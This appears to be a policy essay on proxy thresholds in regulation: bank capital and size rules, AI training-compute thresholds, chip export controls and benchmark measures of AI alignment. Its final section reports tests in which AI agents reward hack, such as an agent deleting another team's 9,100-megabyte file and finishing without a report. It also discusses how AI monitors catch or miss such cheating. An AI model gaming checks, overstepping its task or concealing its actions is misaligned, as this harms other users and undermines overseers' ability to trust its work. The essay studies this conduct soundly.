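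This case is the best evidence that an emergency can leave time to build a new measure. The regulators still relied on old numbers, choosing the banks by total assets and using familiar capital ratios as the pass mark. But each bank's result depended on what examiners thought of thousands of loans, so no bank could work it out from its balance sheet.

The banks lobbied over their results. The Wall Street Journal reported that some had persuaded the Federal Reserve to reduce the amounts required of them in the final weeks, and that Citigroup's requirement had dropped from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. A measure that depends on judgement gives companies room to argue, although here the banks did so before the results were published, and their objections may have corrected some real mistakes.

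Economists often credit the tests with restoring confidence. But the effect of the tests is hard to separate from that of the money behind them, because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own. In July 2010, European regulators published a test of 91 banks, backed by much weaker guarantees, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The European test had ignored possible losses on government bonds that banks meant to keep until they matured. So a more detailed measure can also mislead, and it may do more damage than a crude one if people trust it more.

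Congress made stress tests a regular duty in 2010. American regulators had a great advantage in 2009 because their examiners already worked inside the banks and had the legal power to demand loan records.

### The dog and the frisbee

Regulators can measure a bank's capital in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ (each asset × its risk weight, added together)

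A hypothetical bank has $3 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. It holds $50 billion of government bonds with a risk weight of zero, $40 billion of mortgages weighted at 50 percent and $10 billion of business loans weighted at 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets total $30 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 10 percent, while its leverage ratio is 3 percent. If a new model cut the mortgage weight to 20 percent, the risk-weighted ratio would rise to almost 17 percent, even though the bank would hold the same assets.

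Before 2008, the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, relied on risk weights and let many large banks calculate their own, because regulators wanted capital to match risk. After the crash, regulators added a leverage limit as a backstop. Switzerland set one for UBS and Credit Suisse within about three months of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and gave them five years to comply. The international minimum of 3 percent came in December 2010, 27 months after the collapse, and became binding only in 2018.

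In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argue that regulators should follow simple rules, like a dog that catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays constant. To test whether the simple leverage ratio would have given better warning than the risk-weighted ratio, they took about 100 of the world's largest banks, all with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, and compared those that later failed with those that survived. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly, but their leverage ratios did, at the 1 percent level. A ratio that used the stock market's valuation of the bank did better still, with about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted ratio.

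Later research mostly supports this for large banks. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted failures of large banks in several countries better than more complex ones did. Their simulations suggest this is because complex models do worse when there are few past cases to learn from and extreme events are common. The researchers also combined a handful of indicators into a short series of yes-or-no questions, which predicted failures about as well as standard statistical models that needed more information.

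The simple leverage ratio does not always predict bank failure better than the risk-weighted capital ratio. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 banks that failed between 2008 and 2012. Leverage was the better predictor for large banks, but both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Small banks with ordinary loans had less scope to use models to make their risks look smaller, and there are thousands of such banks to provide data for setting the risk weights.

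Supporters of simple rules tend to overlook that most of the banks outside the United States had no leverage limit in 2006, so they had much more reason to reduce their risk-weighted assets than to manipulate their leverage. This weakens the comparison, because the risk-weighted measure had been under pressure for years and the leverage ratio mostly had not. Goodhart's law would predict that the leverage ratio becomes somewhat less reliable once it is binding.

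Banks have found ways to manage the leverage ratio. Lehman moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of two quarters in 2008 to make its leverage look lower to investors. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that European banks, which reported the ratio for the last day of each quarter, cut back their short-term lending around that day. A leverage limit also requires as much capital for a safe bond as for a risky loan, which makes risky loans relatively more attractive. Regulators therefore kept the risk weights as well.

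Regulators have since added exceptions. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve let large banks leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of the calculation for a year, because it feared the limit would stop them from trading bonds during the pandemic. In November 2025 American regulators loosened the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. The measure is still much simpler than risk weighting, though it has become more complicated.

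### Fifty billion dollars

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, became law in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. It required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress used asset size as a proxy for the risk that a bank's failure would damage the whole economy.

Bankers complained that the Dodd-Frank Act's threshold of $50 billion in assets covered ordinary regional lenders, and Barney Frank himself came to agree that it was too low. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just below $50 billion for years. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve imposed fairly light requirements on most of those banks.

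Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Its customers were mostly technology companies, and it put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Around 94 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

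The old threshold would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, which was four times that size. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, gives some support to blaming the 2018 law for the bank's failure. Under the earlier rules the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and the review estimates that it would have fallen 17 percent short of that requirement in February 2023. It would also have faced official stress tests sooner, but it might well have passed them, because their scenarios assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis.

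Supervisors had also noticed many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the review criticises supervisors for not forcing it to act. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, put most of the blame on supervision and thought the case for tougher rules was weak. Weak supervision and weak rules are hard to separate as causes, since the review also found that the change of policy after 2018 had made supervisors less assertive.

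Rapid growth and customers who all talked to each other made this bank fragile, and a size threshold measures neither, whether it is set at $50 billion or $250 billion. A threshold can still be a reasonable way to choose which banks to inspect, as it was in 2009, but only if inspectors then examine what size doesn't measure.

The emergency response in March 2023 took two days and relied on regulators' discretion. Regulators used an exception in existing law for threats to the whole financial system to protect every deposit at the bank, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. They treated the bank as a danger to the system, although Congress had placed it below its main threshold. Congress had not lowered that threshold again by the end of 2025.

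### The cases against the predictions

The table compares the cases with the three predictions: counts, categories already in law, and official discretion.

| Case | Time to decision | (a) Counts | (b) Categories already in law | (c) Official discretion | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID tests, 2020 | 16 days after ministers took over testing | A public target, but it bound no company | No | Ministers chose the figure and how to count it | Became a target for capacity within two months |
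| Liquids in cabins, 2006 | Hours for the ban, almost 7 weeks for the limit | Only in the relaxed version | Security powers, but no ready definition | The original bans | Still in force at many airports 19 years later |
| Bank stress tests, 2009 | 86 days | $100 billion in assets decided who took part | Existing capital ratios set the pass mark | Examiners' judgement of losses | Became a regular duty |
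| Leverage limits, from 2008 | 3 months in Switzerland, 27 months internationally | Yes | Partly, since the US already had a version | Little at first | Exceptions in 2020, looser in the US from 2025 |
| Dodd-Frank threshold, 2010 | 22 months | Yes | Existing definition of a bank holding company | Between $100 billion and $250 billion, after 2018 | Raised fivefold in 2018 |

The two slowest cases, the leverage minimum and the Dodd-Frank threshold, are the clearest examples of (a), because doubling either number would have changed what banks had to do or which banks had to do it. The British target fails that test because no company had to comply with it. It is evidence that ministers in a hurry like to announce numbers, but not that they regulate by them. For the quickest binding decisions (the liquids bans and the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors), officials used broad powers and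 no threshold. This looks more like Porter's history of the Army engineers, in which the standard number came later and in response to challenge, than like officials using the most readily available count.

None of the cases is a strong example of (b), but that could be because of how people choose cases. When a government quietly applies an old definition to a new problem, it produces no memorable number, so people may be less likely to choose that case.

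The counts also varied greatly in quality, for reasons that had little to do with how simple they were. Leverage worked fairly well for large banks because capital absorbs losses, so a bank with very little of it can fail after a small mistake. A test kit in the post does nothing to stop an infection until someone uses it and acts on the result. It also mattered who did the counting. Hancock's department set the target, decided what counted as a test and announced the total, while the statistics regulator could only write letters. The American examiners in 2009 had no target of their own and could overrule the banks' figures.

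## Training compute, chips and model counts

The case for counting computation resembles the case for counting a bank's capital. Developers who use more computation usually get a more capable model, which can do more harm if it misbehaves or someone misuses it. Both links are weaker than the one between capital and bank failure, and the link between computation and capability seems to have weakened further in 2026.

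*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why compute appeals to regulators. Developers need data, algorithms and hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, but governments can detect, count and withhold chips, which come from only a few suppliers. A limit on training compute has only some of these advantages, because officials normally rely on developers to report how much they used.

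*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so rules based on it apply mainly to companies with a lot of money.

### From chips to operations

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that training sets. To learn from one token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. That gives a simple formula:

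training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For comparison, Erben and colleagues give a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation for long texts and comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵, which makes the short formula's estimate about 6 percent too low. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those.

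The same total can be worked out from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak achieved

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training usually achieves between 20 and 60 percent of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. At 40 percent, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days:

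10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

A developer could do this with 29,000 chips in 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ would need only 2,900 chips for the same time.

An estimate of training compute based only on the number of chips and days can be badly wrong. Running the chips at 60 percent of their peak speed instead of 20 percent triples the total, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic can double it again. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations, since a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a lie.

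### Where governments drew the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as the largest model released in 2024, so the main threshold may never have applied to a released model. California's SB 53 later used the same 10²⁶ figure.

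Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its provider then has the same duties. In Schauer's terms, the threshold is therefore closer to evidence of danger than to a strict rule, since officials may set it aside when it misclassifies a model.

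A lower compute threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission raised it from 10²² FLOP in its draft guidelines to 10²³ in the final version, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules for general-purpose models if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), names loss of control and attacks on computer systems among the risks that the largest providers must address. A Commission question-and-answer page adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*,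 reported that an internal document had put off the detailed criteria for designating models. This probably leaves the Commission more dependent on the compute threshold than legislators intended.

### What belongs in the total

The AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, which its preamble says includes activities meant to improve a model before release. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters and excluding failed experiments. They would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Developers can reuse such data, and an auditor may not be able to tell where it came from. But the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model, so this simpler definition fits poorly with the law.

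The problem is most serious for *distillation*, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and has 500 billion active parameters. It processes 5 trillion tokens to train a student with 50 billion parameters:

- the teacher's work: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴
- the student's training: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁴

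The total is 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU line, although the student was trained using a model far above it. If the student were simply trained on text the teacher had already generated, the experts' method would count only the second figure. The student would probably be less capable than the teacher, but it might still have the ability that worried regulators.

If a developer joins ten models of 10²⁵ operations each into one, the training compute of the result could be counted as 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues recommend the lower figure because joining models tends to combine abilities the models already had. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but know of no evidence that anyone does.

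Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure for one of the riskiest models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Some entire models have been trained with about that much compute, and removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of it.

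### How many models each line would cover

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above each line. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models. They then divided that training share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that covered 90 percent of the runs.

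| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by year end | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, total by year end | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed compute threshold covers more new models each year, while one that moves with the largest training run covers about 15 new ones a year. A small office could manage that number, and Erben and colleagues also think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a moving threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret. It also allows models to become steadily more powerful without covering more of them.

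The forecast's ranges contained the true numbers of models from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the researchers used data from those same years to build the simulation. The forecast may be too low because the database leaves out obscure models. But the database also includes models that European or American rules might not reach, such as those sold only in China.

Staffing matters as much as the number of models. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the number of models matches the median forecast for the end of 2026, that is about one person for every two models. A serious evaluation can take a team weeks. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, partly so that the AI Office could focus on fewer models.

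### Drift

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year, a model just under a line *T* after *t* years can do what once needed:

T × gᵗ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes *g* about 2.8, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. For a line at 10²⁶, the table uses *g* = 3, and *g* = 10 as an example of much faster progress.

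| Years after the line was set | Exempts what once needed, if *g* = 3 | If *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

The regulator would have to divide the compute threshold by *g* each year to keep covering the same ability. With *g* at 3, the American threshold of October 2023 would have had to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations by late 2026, which is below the EU's threshold.

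The rate for 2026 is uncertain but may well be higher than the historical rate. OpenAI has published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text or code after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this doesn't mean that *g* is seven times higher. The data also come from one company, which measured the loss on its own code. Vladimir_Nesov, an online commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that new methods in 2026 gave roughly a threefold gain in efficiency, which would be close to the historical rate.

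Drift does not automatically justify lowering the line. An ability that looks dangerous when one company has it may be less so once defenders have it too. If hospitals use AI to find and fix flaws in their networks, a model that can find the same flaws is less of a threat. A regulator who lowered the line every year would also have to deal with many more models. The EU's experts therefore want reviews twice a year that consider efficiency, new abilities and the number of models covered.

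### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took considerably fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN relays a clarification that the figure includes the training that follows the first stage.

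McCandlish said that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that outsiders had overestimated how closely compute tracked it. He thought a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could miss capable models. That is a serious problem, at least if the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

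But "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the line, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too. If so, the line would identify the company's most powerful models and miss many of the others. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in early 2025, when it told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model, though it expected future models to be much bigger.

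Anthropic has an interest in this debate, but its proposal doesn't obviously serve that interest. McCandlish said a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. He also acknowledged that competitors would benefit from the disclosure. Outsiders can't easily confirm the figures or the comparison with other companies.

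If he is right about Anthropic's efficiency, one proposed check on false reports becomes less useful. Erben and colleagues suggest that officials investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would flag companies that had found a better method as well as those that had hidden part of a training run.

Anthropic recommended lowering a US threshold to 10²⁵ about a year after the EU's experts recommended raising theirs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Anthropic wants to avoid missing capable models, while the experts wanted to keep the list manageable for a small office, so the recommendations conflict less than they appear to. A single threshold can't meet both aims for long. With *g* at 3, a tenfold cut would make up for about two years of drift.

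### Computing after the first stage

A model's ability also depends on how much computation it does for each task. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10¹² operations per token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ operations. If the model first spends 100,000 tokens reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much computation and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, although its training compute is the same.

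Whether a limit covers running models as well as training them matters more as companies use models as agents that work through long tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit on chips would affect agents already in use, because the same chips can train models or run them. A limit on training compute could stop companies from training successors to those agents, but it would not affect the agents already running, even if they had caused the emergency.

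Developers have also shifted some effort to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Total training compute includes this stage but counts each operation the same as one in pretraining, though the two may contribute very different amounts to a particular ability.

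OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as a measure. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels until they can better understand and monitor models. This would deal with one kind of drift, since a more efficient training method shows up directly as a lower loss. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it "directionally much better than just compute".

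Loss also has weaknesses. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would be worthwhile as one measure among several, but that developers could game it. They suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Training compute is harder to manipulate in this way because the operations must run on real machines.

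### Chips built to fit a limit

American export controls on AI chips show how a limit on hardware can go wrong. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that passed two tests. One was a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 624 by the 8-bit length gave it a score of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. It could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, the minimum for the second test. Because the A100 met both tests, Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence.

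Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the newer and much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The slower connections hampered training, where thousands of chips have to work together, but engineers could partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It was one of the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024, and it would also have been well below the EU's threshold.

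In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test, so the H800's score alone was enough to restrict it. Officials also added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from getting around the score limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score was 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's, but it had more and faster memory than the H100. This made it much better at running models than expected from its score, because that work often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory.

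The H20 chip was within the government's export limit but performed well in a respect the limit didn't measure. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export it anyway, then allowed sales again that summer. By then officials were making decisions about a named product, much as they might about a named AI company in an emergency.

The export controls made chips harder to get, and a redesigned chip is still worse than the original for some purposes, but the controls were less effective at holding back Chinese models. The gap between what the rule measures and what it is meant to achieve is wider here than with a simple count of chips. An order that let each data centre keep 10,000 chips would give manufacturers little reason to redesign them until officials took account of how powerful each chip was. Officials would then need a score like the one in the export rules, or a conversion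 to H100-equivalents, which manufacturers could design around.

### A line as a first filter

Dean Ball applied Scott's argument to compute thresholds in April 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He writes that policymakers wanted to make AI legible after chatbots took the public by surprise, and settled on operations as the unit of measurement. Ball thinks this measure won't last, though he doesn't think legibility is bad in itself.

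His main reason is economic. Some laws impose stricter rules on larger companies, as the Dodd-Frank Act did with banks. Companies may try to stay below such a threshold, as New York Community Bancorp did for years, but they generally want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that companies want to reduce even without a law, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. He gives the example of a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters.

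Ball sees two options for a government that keeps the threshold. It can raise the threshold as the largest models grow, but then the rules cover a few big companies while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. Or it can leave the threshold unchanged, and the rules will eventually cover much of the industry. McCandlish's disclosure supports the first half of this argument quite strongly. The second half is less certain, since only two publicly available models were known to be above 10²⁶ in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24.

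Ball also argues that rules for the largest companies would add little because those companies already take safety seriously. This is his weakest point, because a regulator would want to find out, among other things, whether a company is careful enough. But he accepts that reporting requirements could remain for the largest training runs, so he is less opposed to compute thresholds than his title suggests. He would rather adapt existing laws and develop better standards for testing models than make compute the trigger for regulation.

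In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. If governments use compute thresholds, she thinks they should adjust them as the field develops and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually want compute to determine which models officials examine, and the examination to determine what happens next. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler's argument that thresholds are useful as an initial filter. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues take much the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Under this approach, it matters little that many large models are harmless, because their developers can release them after running some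 required tests.

The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (October 2024) that compute thresholds protect small companies. Without one, he says, a government looking for dangerous abilities would have to test every new model. Startups would struggle to pay for this, and officials would spend most of their time on models nobody had reason to fear. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can only be measured after release. Training compute is known earlier, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to test the result.

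Hashim anticipated the objection about inference, and suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps for inference, or covering any model that matches the abilities of those above the threshold. He admits the last option is "a bit of a fudge". It would cover efficient models, but officials would have to test a model's abilities to find out whether the rule applied to it, which is much of the work the threshold was supposed to save.

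The central disagreement is about models below the compute threshold. Using the threshold as a first filter makes it much less harmful to flag a safe model by mistake, but nobody tests the dangerous models that the filter misses. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this, provided that officials have some other way of noticing them, such as random samples, complaints or incident reports.

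Hashim defends compute thresholds mainly for risks that have not yet appeared. He wrote that new dangers would probably emerge first in the models with the most training compute, which was a reasonable generalisation at the time and may still hold for the very largest models. It is less helpful in an emergency, when a danger has already appeared in one model and officials need to know which others can do the same thing. An order to shut down every model with at least as much training compute could stop larger models that lack the dangerous ability and leave a smaller distilled copy running.

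### Regulating companies instead

Ball's comparison with banks suggests regulating companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose covering companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. One possible threshold is a billion dollars a year. The law could then require a covered company to manage the risks of everything it does, including models it uses internally and never releases.

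Regulating developers by their size would avoid several of the problems with counting operations. A large developer could not escape the law by training more efficiently, and officials would not have to decide whether an update was a new model or how to count the compute used by a teacher model. A university or startup with one unusually large model would also be spared. If a company had one model above 10²⁶ operations and ten below it, all eleven could be subject to the same duties. SB 53 already combines the two approaches by placing its strictest duties on developers that exceed thresholds for both compute and revenue.

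Spending is still a proxy, and accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as research. A company could also move work to a subsidiary or a partner, so the law would need to treat related companies as one. More importantly, a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply. DeepSeek's parent was not among the world's largest companies, and a rule aimed at the largest American companies would have missed it even if the rule could have been enforced in China.

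Rules that apply to companies should work fairly well in the first days of an emergency, when a few developers hold the most capable models and officials know how to reach them. But they would miss anyone who had already downloaded one of these models, as would an order that names a company.

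## Measuring alignment and deployment context

Officials use compute thresholds as proxies for things they would rather know directly, such as how a model behaves. The argument that haste produces bad rules relies on the premise that officials need proxies because nobody can count alignment or deployment context, which is only partly true. By December 2026 anyone could look up, to one decimal place, how often each of 20 AI models had cheated in a set of tests. It is much less clear what such a figure measures, or whether a law could safely depend on it.

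### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety flaws, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tests measures *reward hacking*, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan put agents through 25 scenarios involving ordinary work and recorded the share of runs in which each agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

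| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be luck, so the table is useful to a company choosing an agent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

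Smaller differences mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If a law set the limit at 5 percent, nobody could tell from this test whether the model complied. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point on either side would take about 1,500 independent runs, and repeating the same 25 scenarios would still reveal little about other scenarios.

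The score is also an average. A model could get 0.8 percent by cheating in one run out of 125 whatever the task, or by cheating a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others:

(20% + 24 × 0%) ÷ 25 = 0.8%

The second model would be much more dangerous to anyone whose work resembled that one scenario.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. To be 95 percent confident that a model does something terrible in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without seeing it once, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A failure rate also doesn't measure how severe each failure is. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect.

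Cheating is also only one part of alignment and safety. In another of Gray Swan's tests, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks. A regulator who wanted a single safety score would have to decide how much each kind of failure matters.

### Catching the cheats

AISI used an AI monitor to go through the logs and label which runs involved cheating. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and calls the results lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The American standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its tool found. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed, and NIST warns against treating its figures as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

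Researchers at Meta tested how well AI models do this detective work, as 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes. They collected 169 logs of agents doing research, 41 with real cheating and 128 with cheating that the researchers had inserted. A log contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The researchers scored each model on a scale that combines precision, the share of flagged commands that really were cheats, with recall, the share of cheats it flagged:

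F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 100. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 64.9, and all but two scored below 53. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run involved any cheating, so a monitor may do better at producing an overall rate. But its errors can still distort the comparison between models:

measured rate = true rate × share of cheats caught + (1 − true rate) × share of honest runs flagged

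Suppose a monitor catches 70 percent of the runs in which a model cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs. If a model cheats in 2 percent of its runs, the monitor would flag about 3.4 percent, overstating the cheating rate, and more than half of the flagged runs would be honest. If a model cheats in 60 percent of its runs, the monitor would flag about 43 percent, understating the rate.

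*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this by building known loopholes into its tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but an agent that invents a different cheat could still escape notice.

Results also depend heavily on what the tester tells the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, in 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Stricter instructions reduced the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models at some point cheated more after a warning. If a law required a rate below 10 percent, a few sentences in the instructions could determine whether these models passed as a group.

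### Models that recognise a test

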